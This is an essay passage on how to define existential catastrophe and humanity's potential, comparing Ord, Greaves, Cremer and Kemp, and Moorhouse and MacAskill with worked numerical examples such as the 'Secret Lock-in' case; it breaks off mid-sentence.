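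Bad luck isn't part of this difference. Suppose a comet that nobody can deflect has a 10% chance of destroying humanity, and the future will otherwise be worth 100 if people act as well as possible. Best-policy value is then 90. It rises to 100 if the comet misses and falls to 0 if it hits, so the average stays at 90. So unlike best-case value, best-policy value can rise, but only through luck.

Good conduct doesn't raise best-policy value, because the best policy already includes it. If the blocs avoid the seizure, expected value rises from 45 to 60 and best-policy value stays at 70. If the resistance unites behind its plan, expected value rises from 1 to 30, but best-policy value was already 30. Expected value and best-policy value both rise to 100 only when the uprising succeeds. Greaves mentions that we could define an existential eucatastrophe as a drastic increase in potential, though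 she finds this more awkward than using expected value. On that definition, if potential is best-policy value, people could never cause a eucatastrophe merely by doing what they should.

Best-policy value has an advantage over expected value when a disaster is both avoidable and expected. In the earlier case where a totalitarian takeover was 95% likely, the takeover lowered expected value only from 14.5 to 10. If good conduct could have prevented the takeover, and the 10% chance of later escape depends only on luck, best-policy value falls from 100 to 10. Best-policy value doesn't treat the takeover as a smaller loss because people's bad habits made it more likely.

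But best-policy value doesn't change when an event only makes mistakes more likely. Suppose that a border incident between the blocs raises the probability of a seizure from one half to nine tenths. Expected value falls from 45 to 33, but best-policy value stays at 70 because the blocs can still avoid the seizure. Someone who tracked only humanity's potential would therefore see no reason to have prevented the incident.

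### Whose potential, and by whose values?

In Ord's definition, "humanity" refers to the agents whose actions determine what is achievable. He said he didn't mean to exclude the value of animals, the environment or our successors. He focused on humans because they are the only beings we know of who can respond to moral reasons. He thought the value of what humans do depends partly on how it affects non-humans.

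In the discussion of *Longtermist (especially x-risk) terminology has biasing assumptions*, a commenter called Pablo defended Ord by quoting his explanation. Another, Fai, answered that phrases such as "future of humanity" and "future people" still lead readers to think only about humans, even if they have read the explanation. Pablo granted that "humanity's potential" might suggest the value that humans can experience rather than the value they can create. The two may differ greatly. If a future contained human lives worth 90 in total and animal lives worth −60, humans would experience 90 but create only 30. Pablo considered "potential of human agency" as a replacement, but thought it sounded unnatural.

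Cremer and Kemp (2021), in *Democratising Risk*, criticised the values behind the word "potential". They accepted that Ord's definition is more neutral in theory than Bostrom's, which refers to technological maturity, but argued that Ord still describes potential in "techno-utopian" terms. The last chapter of his book dwells on expansion into space, and he counts a permanent return to life without agriculture as an existential catastrophe. They wrote that it is unclear why a long future without industry would be abhorrent to people who value virtue, freedom or equality.

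A defender of Ord can answer that his definition lets these people apply their own values, so they can share the definition and still disagree about what counts as an existential catastrophe. A small, equal society that never industrialises might have 1% of the value of the best future on one moral view and 90% on another. Getting stuck in such a society would be an existential catastrophe on the first view and a minor loss on the second, while extinction would be an existential catastrophe on both.

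Cremer and Kemp reply that an abstract definition can hide its users' values without removing them. They found Bostrom's explicit commitments easier to reject or counterbalance because readers can see them. In a later version of the article, *Democratising Risk* (2024), they concluded that defining existential risk by the loss of value "invariably ties the field to a particular group's value system". This is a serious problem for anyone who publishes a single probability of existential catastrophe, since the figure depends on which futures its author counts as bad. It is less serious for someone who states the values used or gives separate figures for different moral views.

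Cremer and Kemp also argued that Ord's plan for humanity is circular. Ord thinks that we should first reach "existential security", where existential risk is low and stays low, and only then undertake a "long reflection" on which future would best realise our potential. But they argued that we can't tell whether our potential is secure if we don't yet know what it is. They acknowledged a reasonable reply, which is that people can agree to prevent some catastrophes without having decided which future is best. Almost nobody wants to live through a nuclear winter, and an asteroid strike could remove many options that might be good.

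Ord's plan resembles that of the planner who keeps land wild until its value becomes clear. People can place a high value on surviving, learning and then choosing, even if they can't yet say what they will choose. This removes much of the circularity, but it works only if humanity can keep its options open without first deciding between values. Cremer and Kemp thought humanity almost certainly could not.

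Their example was an article in which Bostrom discussed extreme, ubiquitous surveillance as a defence against existential threats. Suppose surveillance would lower the chance of extinction from 20% to 10% but create a 15% chance of a permanent authoritarian regime, and that a free future is worth 100 and extinction 0. Surveillance then lowers expected value from 80 to 75 if the regime would be worth 0, but raises it to 82.5 if the regime would be worth 50. People who disagree about how good life would be under the regime will therefore disagree about the surveillance, and they have to decide before the long reflection begins.

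Ord wrote that "we will have time to think" if we steer humanity to a place of safety. Cremer and Kemp asked who "we" are, since some people will accept risks that others reject. In his talk, Ord said that humanity's future is "almost entirely within humanity's control". That may be true of everyone acting together, but no group that could now carry out his plan has that much control. Cremer and Kemp wanted a wider range of people to decide, through deliberative democratic processes, which risks are worth taking. Their proposal is about who should choose the policy, so the result can still be measured against best-policy value once people have agreed on what they value.

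Cremer and Kemp proposed studying extinction risk separately from the ethics of different possible societies. This would make some estimates less controversial, but a study limited to extinction would leave out permanent tyranny, which people with very different values want to avoid. They also suggested that researchers might begin by specifying the dystopias that are bad under most theories of value.

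Ord is harder to defend against their complaint about vague thresholds, because he left them vague deliberately. Convergence Analysis suggested defining an existential catastrophe as the destruction of "the vast majority" of humanity's potential, and using a separate category for smaller lasting losses. The blocs' seizure, which destroys 43% of best-policy value, would belong in that second category. Greaves thinks some vagueness is desirable because the concept itself is vague. Vagueness is acceptable in a general term, but researchers who want to compare estimates still have to agree on a number.

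### Categories and expected value

*Longtermist (especially x-risk) terminology has biasing assumptions* objected to the vocabulary for almost the opposite reason. Its author, Arepo, wanted people to compare expected values and thought that terms such as "existential catastrophe" and "unrecoverable" encouraged them to sort events into categories instead. Arepo thought categories suited things that differ in kind, like plants and animals, but not things that differ mainly in size, like mountains and hills.

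If an "unrecoverable" state is one from which success is improbable, humanity may already be in one, since on some assumptions it is very unlikely to avoid premature extinction. The label is also little help in deciding what to do. One disaster might make extinction much more likely than another would, but be far less probable or much harder to prevent, so people would still need to estimate expected values to decide which to prioritize.

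Arepo also thought the vocabulary favoured particular moral views. If everyone came to reject the idea that it is better for more happy people to exist, humanity might live happily on Earth until the sun died and never settle other planets. By the standard of the rejected idea, this would be an existential catastrophe, although nobody alive would recognise it as one. Arepo accepted such views about population but considered the terminology "needlessly biasing", and wanted people to discuss how long humanity lasts separately from how good its future is.

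Replacing "potential" with "expected value" wouldn't remove that disagreement, because people would still have to assign a value to the happy civilisation that stays on Earth. The case against rigid categories is stronger, but it doesn't count against measuring potential by best-policy value, which is itself an expected value and can change by any amount. Expected value alone can't distinguish the complacent civilisation, headed for a future worth 10 though it could reach one worth 100, from a civilisation whose planet could never support a future worth more than 10.

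## Whose probabilities, and at what moment: Greaves's analysis, 2023 and 2024

Greaves preferred expected value to potential, but expected value depends on probabilities, and people with different evidence have good reason to assign different ones. Cotton-Barratt and Ord had asked for objective probabilities, so that discovering an approaching comet would not itself count as a catastrophe, but they left open what those were. In a 2023 working paper, published in *The Monist* in 2024, Greaves asks how to choose the probabilities, comparing several options. She also asks what it means for an event to "bring about" a loss of expected value, and the answers to the two questions depend on each other.

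### Helping someone across the road

She first considers a definition that needs no probabilities. On this ex post definition, an existential catastrophe is an event that actually causes the loss of a large fraction of the value of humanity's future. Nobody can be certain at the time that an event is one. In her example of a dictatorship with a 1% chance of being overthrown, the takeover has about a 99% probability of being an existential catastrophe, and people would find out whether it was one only when the regime fell or humanity died out.

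People can still use the definition to set priorities. Existential risk is the probability, judged beforehand, that such an event will happen, so anything that makes a lasting takeover less likely reduces the risk.

The definition has the strange consequence that even a trivial act can be an existential catastrophe, because it can affect who is later born. Suppose you help somebody across the road, and this changes who exists in later generations and, through them, leads to a permanent totalitarian takeover a century later. Your help then caused humanity to lose most of its future, so it meets the definition.

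Greaves finds this "arguably a little strange", but she thinks it may be the right result. It wouldn't justify spending enormous resources to stop people helping each other across roads, because refusing to help could just as easily lead to a takeover. If each choice has a one in a billion chance of doing so, they have the same expected value, even though one of them may turn out to have led to the loss of almost everything. The result is an odd use of the word "catastrophe", but it doesn't make anyone's decisions worse.

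We might say instead that helping caused a catastrophe without being one, since nothing bad happened at the crossing. The Boxing Day tsunami of 2004 counts as a catastrophe partly because we think of the deaths as part of the tsunami. Greaves rejects the requirement that the harm be part of the event when it comes to existential catastrophes. Most of the value lost through a totalitarian takeover is lost over the whole future that follows, so the requirement would exclude the central examples. She is not sure that it works even for ordinary disasters, since the educational and economic after-effects of COVID-19 plausibly help determine how great a catastrophe the pandemic was.

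Another option is to count a loss only if the event leads to it by a predictable route, or by one that small changes in circumstances wouldn't have prevented. This excludes the crossing but still counts the takeover. But a predictable loss of value is almost the same as a loss of expected value, and Greaves thinks it may be more natural to define existential catastrophe directly in terms of expected value.

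### From evidence to expected value

The value of each possible future is fixed, so an event can change expected value only by changing the probabilities. Greaves begins with *evidential probabilities*, the probabilities that a body of evidence supports, whatever anyone believes. They depend on who is judging and when, since people have different evidence and acquire more over time. She doesn't settle who the evaluator should be, but it might be the speaker, or perhaps humanity as a whole.

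The evaluator's actual beliefs would be less suitable, because a bad day or a tingle in the little finger might make somebody far more pessimistic about humanity's future without being an existential catastrophe.

But the evidence may not support a single set of probabilities. Suppose humanity's future has an expected value of 90, and a takeover would lower its value to 5 if the regime proved permanent and to 80 if it didn't. If the evidence is consistent with any probability of permanence from 0.4 to 0.6, the expected value after a takeover could be anywhere from 50 down to 35, a loss of 44% to 61%. With a threshold of 50%, reasonable people with the same evidence and values could then disagree about whether a takeover would be an existential catastrophe. Greaves accepts that the answer may be indeterminate in such cases.

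The natural reading, that an event brings about a loss of expected value if it makes the evaluator's probabilities worse, misclassifies some of the clearest cases. Human extinction leaves no evaluator whose probabilities could become worse. A dictatorship might be permanent even though its subjects always have good reason to expect it to fall soon, so their probabilities may never reflect the loss. If they learn years after the takeover that the regime is permanent, their probabilities change then rather than when the loss occurred.

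Greaves therefore leaves the passage of time out of it. We take the evaluator's probabilities at one moment, suppose that the event happens, and compare expected value with and without the supposition. Write *p* for the original probabilities, *p*_C for the probabilities on the supposition that event C happens, and *p*_X for those on the supposition that humanity goes extinct immediately and painlessly. If E[V; *p*] is the expected value of the world under *p*, then C is an existential catastrophe for this evaluator at this time if

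E[V; *p*] − E[V; *p*_C] > α(E[V; *p*] − E[V; *p*_X]).

The left-hand side is the expected value lost through C. The bracket on the right is what would be lost through immediate extinction, which is how she defines the expected value of humanity's future. The threshold α is the "large fraction", such as 50% or 90%.

The formula works only if extinction would be very bad. Suppose humanity's future has an expected value of −10, because of the suffering in it, and extinction is worth 0. With α at 50%, the right-hand side is −5. An event that improved the future from −10 to −8 would give a left-hand side of −2, which is greater than −5, so the formula would classify an improvement as an existential catastrophe. Greaves acknowledges that she is assuming premature extinction would be enormously bad, and says people who disagree need another benchmark. If their objection is that humans harm animals,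 for instance, she suggests using only the intrinsic value of human lives to set the scale.

The formula also requires an estimate of how good the future is now expected to be. *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* noted in 2022 that this is an extra premise, which people can avoid by measuring potential by the best future still open. An event that lowers the future's expected value to 8 destroys 88% of that value if it was 65 beforehand, but only a third if it was 12. Two people can therefore agree about how bad things would be after an event but disagree about whether it would be an existential catastrophe, because one of them expected a better future beforehand.

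### Secret Lock-in

The formula doesn't yet specify how to calculate *p*_C. The standard way to suppose that something happens is *conditioning*, which means discarding every possibility in which it doesn't happen, then scaling up the probabilities of the rest in proportion until they add up to 1. People also do this when they learn that something has happened.

Greaves tests conditioning with a case called Secret Lock-in. A totalitarian dictatorship takes over the world, and life becomes grim for most people. A resistance forms and hopes to overthrow the regime within a generation. Only the dictators' inner circle knows that the regime has powerful AI technology that makes it permanent. Humanity might rationally go on hoping until the end of its existence, or it might discover the truth.

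Intuitively, the catastrophe happened when the dictatorship took over, and the discovery would only inform people of it, but conditioning gives a different result. Suppose that, on the evidence available to ordinary people after the takeover, the probability of lock-in is 0.2. The future is worth 5 if the regime is locked in and 80 if it isn't, so its expected value is 65. Suppose also that convincing proof of lock-in will appear with probability 0.9 if lock-in is real and 0.01 if it isn't.

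The total probability of discovering proof is then 0.188, of which 0.18 comes from cases where lock-in is real. Once proof is discovered, the probability of lock-in rises to 0.18/0.188, or about 96%, and expected value falls to about 8, a loss of 87%. With a loss threshold of 50%, the discovery itself counts as an existential catastrophe.

Greaves notes that one could accept this verdict because it is as harmless as the one about crossing the road. People can't sensibly try to prevent the discovery, because anything that made it less likely would also make good news less likely. In the example, if no proof appears, the expected value of the future rises from 65 to about 78. Averaged over both results, the inquiry leaves the expected value at 65, the same as if it were banned.

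She would still prefer to say that the discovery is evidence of a catastrophe but not itself a catastrophe. To do so, she uses *counterfactual imaging*, an operation developed for decision theory. Imaging takes each possibility in which an event doesn't happen and, rather than discarding it, moves its probability to the possibilities that would have resulted if the event had happened. Each of these receives a share according to the chance that it would have resulted. Everything the event doesn't cause stays as it was.

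The two methods are easiest to compare if we list every combination of lock-in and proof.

| Possibility | Value | Original probability | Conditioned on proof | Imaged on proof |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Locked in, proof appears | 5 | 0.18 | 0.957 | 0.2 |
| Locked in, no proof | 5 | 0.02 | 0 | 0 |
| Not locked in, misleading proof appears | 80 | 0.008 | 0.043 | 0.8 |
| Not locked in, no proof | 80 | 0.792 | 0 | 0 |
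| **Expected value** | | **65** | **8** | **65** |

Finding proof that a regime is locked in doesn't lock it in, so when we image on the discovery, the 0.792 probability in the last row moves to the possibility in which there is no lock-in but people find misleading proof of it. The probability of lock-in stays at 0.2 and the expected value stays at 65, so the discovery is not a catastrophe.

One objection to giving misleading proof a probability of 0.8 is that, if people found proof, the regime would probably be locked in. Greaves replies that this sounds true because we reason backwards, from the discovery to what must have led to it. Philosophers call such a conditional a *backtracking* counterfactual. Imaging uses only counterfactuals that hold the past fixed and consider what would follow from the event. It therefore measures how much harm the discovery would do, not what the resistance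 should believe after finding proof. At that point they should condition on the proof, and become very pessimistic.

The same distinction arises in Newcomb's problem, which the philosopher Robert Nozick made famous in 1969. A very reliable predictor has put a million dollars in a closed box if she predicted that you would take only that box, and nothing if she predicted that you would also take an open box containing a thousand. Taking only the closed box is strong evidence that it contains the million, but your choice can't change what is in it. Conditioning on your choice therefore favours taking one box, while imaging on it favours taking both. Greaves thinks taking both is arguably right. In the 2015 discussion of Cotton-Barratt and Ord, a participant had already complained that treating bad news as a catastrophe sounded like "evidential decision theory", which evaluates acts by conditioning.

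A discovery can still be an existential catastrophe under imaging. Suppose the proof would demoralise the resistance, so that a regime that wasn't locked in would last much longer and the future would be worth 30 rather than 80. Imaging on the discovery then gives an expected value of 25, a loss of 62%. With a threshold of 50%, this discovery would be an existential catastrophe, because it would itself cause the loss.

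The choice between the two methods also affects the right-hand side of the inequality. Suppose humanity's future has an expected value of 65 and an alien civilisation's has an expected value of 50. Humanity's sudden extinction might be evidence that intelligent life is fragile everywhere, which would lower the aliens' expected value to 30. Conditioning on extinction then makes humanity's future appear to be worth 85, because it includes the drop of 20 in the aliens' expected value, whereas imaging gives 65. Greaves pairs conditioning on extinction with conditioning on the event, for consistency, but she notes that this is arguably misguided, and her preferred definition uses imaging for both.

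### Which event was the catastrophe?

If the discovery isn't the catastrophe, the takeover presumably is, though that depends on how we describe the takeover. Suppose the future's expected value was 90 beforehand. On ordinary people's evidence, a takeover would have a 0.2 probability of being locked in, so imaging on "a dictatorship takes over" lowers expected value to 65, a loss of only 28%. If the event is instead "a dictatorship takes over and is locked in", expected value falls to 5, a loss of 94%.

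On the first description, nothing that happens in Secret Lock-in is an existential catastrophe for ordinary people, since neither the takeover nor the discovery crosses the threshold. Greaves wants a locked-in takeover to count even if nobody has evidence of the lock-in, so she needs the second description. This is reasonable because the lock-in is part of what happened, but the description can't include everything that happened. If we described the road crossing as "helping somebody across the road in a way that leads to permanent tyranny", it too would become an existential catastrophe, and whether an event counted would again depend on its actual results.

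The classification also depends on the evaluator. An engineer in the inner circle, who knew before the takeover that the technology would make it permanent, would get 5 from the plain description too. She can call the takeover an existential catastrophe and an ordinary citizen can say it probably isn't one without contradiction, if each is speaking relative to their own evidence. But once he learned what she knew, the citizen would naturally think he had been mistaken, much as the rescuers would accept a correction from someone who knew where the miners were.

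### The problem of old catastrophes

Time causes a similar difficulty. Suppose that a permanent totalitarian regime took over in 2010 and that everyone has known this since. In 2023 somebody asks whether the takeover was an existential catastrophe. The evidence in 2023 already includes the takeover, so supposing that it happened, whether by conditioning or by imaging, changes no probabilities. The loss is therefore zero, and the takeover seems not to count as an existential catastrophe, even though it was the worst event in human history.

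In the first of two replies, Greaves suggests that an event may count as an existential catastrophe relative to one time and not another. Relative to 2023, the takeover isn't one. But anyone who asks whether it *was* one means relative to the time when it happened, and the relevant probabilities are those from before it occurred or became certain to occur. If the future was then worth 90 and the takeover reduced it to 5, the loss was 94%, and nothing people learn later changes that.

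She also replies that philosophers of science face the same problem. On the Bayesian account of confirmation, evidence supports a theory if it raises the theory's probability. Astronomers had known for decades about an anomaly in Mercury's orbit when Einstein showed that general relativity explained it. Their probability for the anomaly was already 1, so it could not raise the probability of anything, yet it plainly supported Einstein's theory. Greaves expects that this problem must have a solution and that a similar one will work for old catastrophes.

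In practice the first reply is the most useful, because it gives people a way to calculate an answer. But it requires a date. A week before the takeover, people might have thought it 95% likely, so most of the expected value would already have been lost. Greaves allows for this by mentioning the moment when a takeover "was determined to occur", but if the takeover became likely gradually, there may be no such moment.

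A participant in the 2015 discussion proposed assessing past expected values using the information we have now. This works for Secret Lock-in. After the discovery, we know the regime was locked in all along, so the future was already worth about 5 the day before and the discovery caused no loss. But we now also know that the takeover happened. If we use everything we know now to assess the expected value in 2009, the takeover was already certain then, so it caused no loss either. We would have to use our present knowledge of the technology while ignoring our present knowledge of the takeover, and the proposal includes no way to separate the two.

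In the same discussion, a reader of Cotton-Barratt and Ord was asked for a real example of a past existential catastrophe and suggested the prehistoric eruption of the Toba supervolcano, which the reader said about 1,000 breeding pairs of humans survived. Another reader doubted, given the present state of the world, that most expected value had been lost. The reply was that the eruption had made extinction very likely at the time. If these claims are right, Toba may have been an existential catastrophe on the evidence of a well-informed observer of the period, who would have thought the later recovery very lucky. On the ex post definition, it was probably not an existential catastrophe.

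### Chances instead of evidence

Objective chances would avoid much of this trouble. The chance that a dictatorship will last can be close to 1 even if nobody has any evidence of it. We can therefore let "brings about" describe a real change over time, and compare the chances before and after. On this definition, an existential catastrophe occurs between an earlier time *t*₁ and a later time *t*₂ if

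E[V; chances at *t*₁] − E[V; chances at *t*₂] > α(E[V; chances at *t*₁] − E[V; chances at *t*₁, imaged on extinction]).

In the working paper, the last term is dated *t*₂. But Greaves defines that term with *t*₁ in the next line and says the fraction is of humanity's expected value "as of *t*₁", so *t*₂ looks like a misprint. The choice of date could affect a borderline case. Suppose that expected value is 100 at *t*₁, that people enjoy 10 of it before *t*₂, and that the total, including this 10, has fallen to 52 by then. The loss is 48. Extinction at *t*₁ would have lost 100, so a threshold of 50% requires a loss of 50, and 48 is too small. Extinction at *t*₂ would lose only 90, because people have already enjoyed the other 10, so the required loss falls to 45 and the same history counts as an existential catastrophe.

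In Secret Lock-in, the takeover lowers the chance of a good future, but the discovery doesn't lower it further. Old catastrophes don't pose a problem either, because the chances in 2009 and 2011 don't depend on what anyone knows in 2023.

Whether a catastrophe has occurred still depends on which dates are compared. In the earlier example of a decline from 100 to 10 in ten equal steps, a catastrophe occurs between the start and the end but not between one step and the next. People who use Greaves's formula at least have to state the interval. The formula can also miss a catastrophe if good luck in the same interval makes up for it. If expected value rises from 50 to 100 and then falls back to 50, there is no net loss between the first date and the last.

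It is harder to say what the chances are. Greaves uses the chances in higher-level theories, because the probabilities of fundamental physics would not work. If physics is deterministic, the actual future always has a fundamental chance of 1, so expected value always equals actual value and no event ever changes it. In the everyday sense, a fair coin has a one in two chance of landing heads, even if its exact motion determines the result. In the same sense, President Kennedy could put the chance of war during the Cuban Missile Crisis at "somewhere between one out of three and even".

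But the many levels above fundamental physics, including chemistry, biology, psychology and the social sciences, may give different chances from one another. Suppose a theory of politics based on how long past dictatorships lasted gives the new regime a 20% chance of being permanent, while a theory that includes the details of the regime's surveillance technology gives 99%. The expected value of the future is 65 on the first theory and 5.75 on the second. Greaves thinks the true large-scale description of Secret Lock-in would include the technology, which seems right, but she doesn't claim to have a general rule for choosing the level.

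Greaves sees three ways forward. One level of description might turn out to be privileged, existential catastrophe might be relative to a level, or we might give up on chances and return to evidence. She leans towards evidence, because relativity to a level seems unhelpfully complicated, but she thinks that people who worry more about old catastrophes could reasonably choose chances.

Her preference doesn't remove the relativity, since evidential probabilities depend on an evaluator and a time. Still, it is usually easier to say whose evidence we are using than which science should describe a dictatorship. In the 2015 discussion of Cotton-Barratt and Ord, one of the report's authors gave a view of objective probability that lies between the two, something like an average of the probabilities of many hypothetical observers. A critic objected that averaging subjective opinions can't produce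 anything objective, and the author agreed that the method needs an objective way of weighting the observers. Weighting them requires deciding which observers count and how much they know, which is another way of choosing the evidence.

### Two readings of "permanent"

None of these definitions requires the loss to be permanent, so even the sadist's short-lived torture can count as an existential catastrophe. Greaves thinks we may want to exclude this case, because the dangers people really worry about would depress welfare throughout humanity's future. Whether requiring permanence would exclude it depends on whether we count value from a fixed date or from each later moment.

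Suppose humanity's future from the 2020s onwards would be worth 100, of which 10 comes before 2200 and 90 after, and the torture is worth −90. Counted from the 2020s, the future is now worth 10, a loss of 90%. Nothing that happens after 2200 can change this, so the loss is permanent if the starting date stays fixed. On the other reading, we ask at each later time whether humanity has lost a large fraction of the value still to come. In 2200 the remaining future is worth 90, as it would have been without the sadist, so the loss is then zero and was not permanent.

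Only the moving date excludes the sadist, but it excludes other cases too. A dictatorship might last for a million years and then collapse, after preventing humanity from achieving 99% of all the value open to it. The people who live afterwards have lost nothing from their remaining future. If a loss has to be large relative to every later time, this one isn't permanent, even though humanity has lost almost all the value it could have achieved. Anyone who wants to count this loss must either use the fixed date, and so count the sadist as well, or specify how long a loss has to last.

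The word "permanent" could also make hindsight matter again. Cotton-Barratt and Ord had dropped it so that a takeover would still count as an existential catastrophe if humanity later escaped. Greaves can keep it and get the same result if it applies to expected welfare, as her description of the central cases suggests. If a takeover imposes a regime under which life is worth nothing and leaves a 10% chance of escape, then on the evidence at the time it reduces the expected value of every later period by at least 90%. A later escape doesn't change the expected loss on that earlier evidence.

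Greaves treats the condition as an example of a more general choice about whether to add descriptive content to the definition. Cotton-Barratt and Ord had each suggested to her that a purely descriptive definition might have advantages, for example in scientific discussions that discourage evaluative terms. She was not persuaded, but she accepted that adding some descriptive content can focus attention on the cases that matter most in practice. The definition could also require that the loss be irreversible, or that it come from badly managed technology. Each added requirement makes the definition more informative, but also more complex and applicable to fewer cases.

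### The preferred definition and its reception

Greaves's preferred definition requires an event to "bring about" a permanent loss of a large fraction of humanity's expected value, where "humanity" means intelligent, sentient life originating on Earth. The fraction is measured relative to immediate, painless extinction. The probabilities are evidential, and "brings about" means that expected value falls when we image those probabilities on the event.

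Greaves expresses unusually strong reservations about this definition. She says that her arguments for evidential probabilities and imaging are not watertight, that one could omit "expected" and use the ex post definition instead, and that there is significant room for reasonable disagreement. She mainly wants people to be clear about which definition they are using.

The definition specifies the knowledge to use (the evaluator's evidence) and the time (the moment of evaluation). It does not specify an agent, because it compares the future after an event with what the evaluator expected, not with what anyone could have achieved. Under this definition, the complacent civilisation that was always headed for a future worth 10 still suffers no catastrophe.

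Vasco Grilo, who posted excerpts from Greaves with his own comments in April 2024, welcomed the condition of permanence because it excludes temporary losses, such as human extinction followed by the evolution of another intelligent species. Suppose that such a species had a 60% chance of evolving and would do as well as we would have done. Human extinction would then lose only 40% of expected value, below either of Greaves's thresholds. This result depends on the broad meaning of "humanity". If the baseline were the extinction of *Homo sapiens* alone, the same event would lose 100%, because the event and the baseline would be identical.

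Later writers have continued to use the older definition. ÓhÉigeartaigh (2025), in *Extinction of the human species*, a review of possible causes of extinction, defines existential risk in Bostrom's words. So does *Beyond Existential Risk*, which focuses more on whether the category is useful than on how to define it. It divides an action's effect on expected value into *existential impact*, which comes from changing the probability of existential catastrophe, and *trajectory impact*, which comes from changing how good the future is if there is no catastrophe.

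In one of its examples, a strong world government would reduce the risk of extinction from bioterrorism from 1% to 0% but make all later civilisation 5% less valuable. If the future would be worth 100 given survival without this government, forming it has an existential impact of +1 and a trajectory impact of −5, so expected value falls from 99 to 95. That loss of about 4% is far too small to be an existential catastrophe on any of Greaves's definitions, but it is four times the gain from removing the risk. Someone who only tried to prevent existential catastrophes would form the government and make the future worse in expectation, even if they had chosen the probabilities carefully.

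A commenter on *Against Maxipok*, a forum post from January 2026 that presents the same argument, replied that most lock-ins with predictable long-term effects might leave the world less than 10% as good as it would otherwise have been. If so, these lock-ins would themselves be existential catastrophes, even if the term requires a loss of 90% of value, and the category would include most of what matters after all. The commenter's claim is about how much value real lock-ins would destroy, so no definition of existential catastrophe can establish it.

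Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance*, face similar choices in a narrower setting, in which a designer decides whether to deploy an AI agent. They reject the best achievable result as a reference point, because an agent can fall far short of it and still do good. They use two other reference points instead. The first is the baseline value, which is the expected value if nobody deploys the agent. The second, typically far lower, is the value of a very simple course of events unrelated to human preferences. The degree of catastrophe depends on how far the agent's performance lies from the first towards the second. If the baseline is 60 and the unrelated course is worth 10, an agent that brings the value down to 20 has gone 80% of the way. A robot that knocks over a vase leaves the value close to the baseline.

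Many writers use probabilities that express the agent's uncertainty, but Marklund and colleagues use the designer's, including uncertainty that comes only from not having had time to think. A designer may be able in principle to write down exactly what she wants, but be unsure before she starts what the result would look like. Greaves's evidential probabilities exclude this kind of uncertainty, because they are whatever the evidence supports, even if nobody has worked it out. Marklund and colleagues use the designer's probabilities from before she has deliberated, so their measure evaluates the process of designing an agent, not the particular agent that results. A process can therefore score well even if, on one occasion, it produces an agent that does terrible damage.

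## A fixed benchmark for the value of the future, 2025 and 2026

On Greaves's definition, the complacent civilisation suffers no catastrophe, because nobody expected anything better of it. Moorhouse and MacAskill measure futures against a much higher standard, a *best feasible future*, which such a civilisation can fall short of. They identify this future by its probability rather than by what any particular person or group can do.

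The essay first describes the best feasible future as what humanity would achieve if events turned out extremely well, and places it at the 99.99th percentile of "our distribution" of possible outcomes. To find it, we would list the possible futures from worst to best, each with its probability, and go up the list until the futures still above that point had a combined probability of one in ten thousand. The essay later replaces "our" distribution with a "well-informed" one, and counts any future at least as good as the 99.99th percentile of that distribution as a best feasible future.

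On a scale where extinction is 0 and the benchmark is 1, a *mostly-great future* is worth more than 0.5, and a near-best future, or *eutopia*, is worth more than 0.9. About one future in ten thousand is better than the benchmark, so values can exceed 1.

### Why not the reader's own probabilities

In a footnote to *Better Futures*, a collected edition of the series, MacAskill (2025) gives two reasons for the change from "our" distribution to a well-informed one.

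If the benchmark were a point on the reader's own distribution, the reader could never be wrong about it. Suppose that in January a reader thinks the 99.99th percentile future is worth 100. In June, after studying space travel, she thinks it is worth 1,000, though her moral views haven't changed. The benchmark would then be 100 in January and 1,000 in June, so she would be right both times, and we couldn't say, as we would like to, that she had discovered a mistake. A future worth 60 would be mostly great in January but reach only 6% of the benchmark in June.

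The other reason is that the benchmark would rise whenever humanity's prospects improved, moving away "like a receding oasis" as people approached it. This happened in the earlier example of the invention, which doubled the value of every outcome open to the two blocs but left their future at 30% of the benchmark. Moorhouse and MacAskill want the term to *rigidly designate* a future, which in philosophy means that it refers to the same future whatever else changes. On their definition, the invention raises the blocs' future from 30% to 60% of the benchmark.

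Fixing the benchmark requires a date, which the definition doesn't include. The natural reading is that the distribution covers the futures possible in 2025, when Moorhouse and MacAskill were writing. Someone who applied the definition to the futures possible in 2125 would get a different benchmark, which might be much lower if humanity had wasted the century.

### An observer of millions of civilisations

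The footnote takes its idea of probability from Forethought's *AGI and Lock-in* (Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman, 2022). *AGI and Lock-in* uses a "pseudo-objective" probability to claim that some institutions would have a very high probability of lasting for a very long time. This kind of probability is meant to express more than somebody's opinion without relying on fully objective probability. We can imagine it as the prediction of an observer who has watched millions of civilisations like ours. This observer knows far more than we do, but still has to treat the weather and the exact DNA of future people as random.

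Moorhouse and MacAskill's distribution likewise reflects the perspective of an observer who is much better informed than we are but doesn't know how chaotic processes will turn out. This ignorance is essential because, if physics is deterministic and the observer knew everything, the actual future would have a probability of 1. It would then be the future at every percentile, including the 99.99th, and humanity would reach 100% of the benchmark whatever it did. Greaves had rejected the chances of fundamental physics for a similar reason.

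It is less clear how much the observer should know. Forecasters can predict the weather further ahead with better data and more computing power, so there may be no sharp line between what is chaotic and what is merely hard to predict. As the observer learns more, the distribution usually narrows, and the benchmark moves closer to what will happen. The definition gives a definite answer only if there is a natural point at which to stop adding to the observer's knowledge.

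Finnveden and colleagues point out that using two kinds of probability lets us call an institution 50% likely to be very stable, meaning we give a 50% chance that it has a high pseudo-objective probability of lasting. We can be unsure where the benchmark is in the same way. The reader who moved from 100 to 1,000 was revising her estimate of a fixed quantity.

The approach also avoids having to name an agent. Ord described lock-in as making key aspects of a civilisation's future "almost impossible to change". Finnveden and colleagues object that this depends on which entities have which options. For example, it is unclear whether a machine built never to want to amend the constitution is able to amend it. They ask instead how probable an amendment is. A percentile likewise replaces the question of what is achievable with one about probability, so nobody has to decide whether a dictator who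 will never resign could resign. Finnveden and colleagues admit that their definition of lock-in can't distinguish a rash decision to freeze society's values from the settled view of a thoughtful society that remains open to changing its mind. The percentile has a drawback too, which is easiest to see with an example.

### Five factors multiplied together

To show how a future can go well in most respects and still lose most of its value, Moorhouse and MacAskill suppose that value is the product of several independent factors, such as happiness, freedom and diversity. Similarly, someone with good health, close friends and plenty of money may have a life far below the best if she is severely depressed. In one of their examples, six factors average 0.78, but their product is only 0.021 because one of them is 0.03.

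Their toy model multiplies five factors, each equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. The average value of the future is therefore (1/2)^5, or about 0.03, and the future at the 75th percentile is worth only 0.034. They put the best feasible future at about 0.48, which is the value at the 99.9th percentile, although they define the best feasible future as the 99.99th.

We can calculate what difference this makes. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum whose distribution is known. If *t* = −ln *x*, the chance that the product is greater than *x* is

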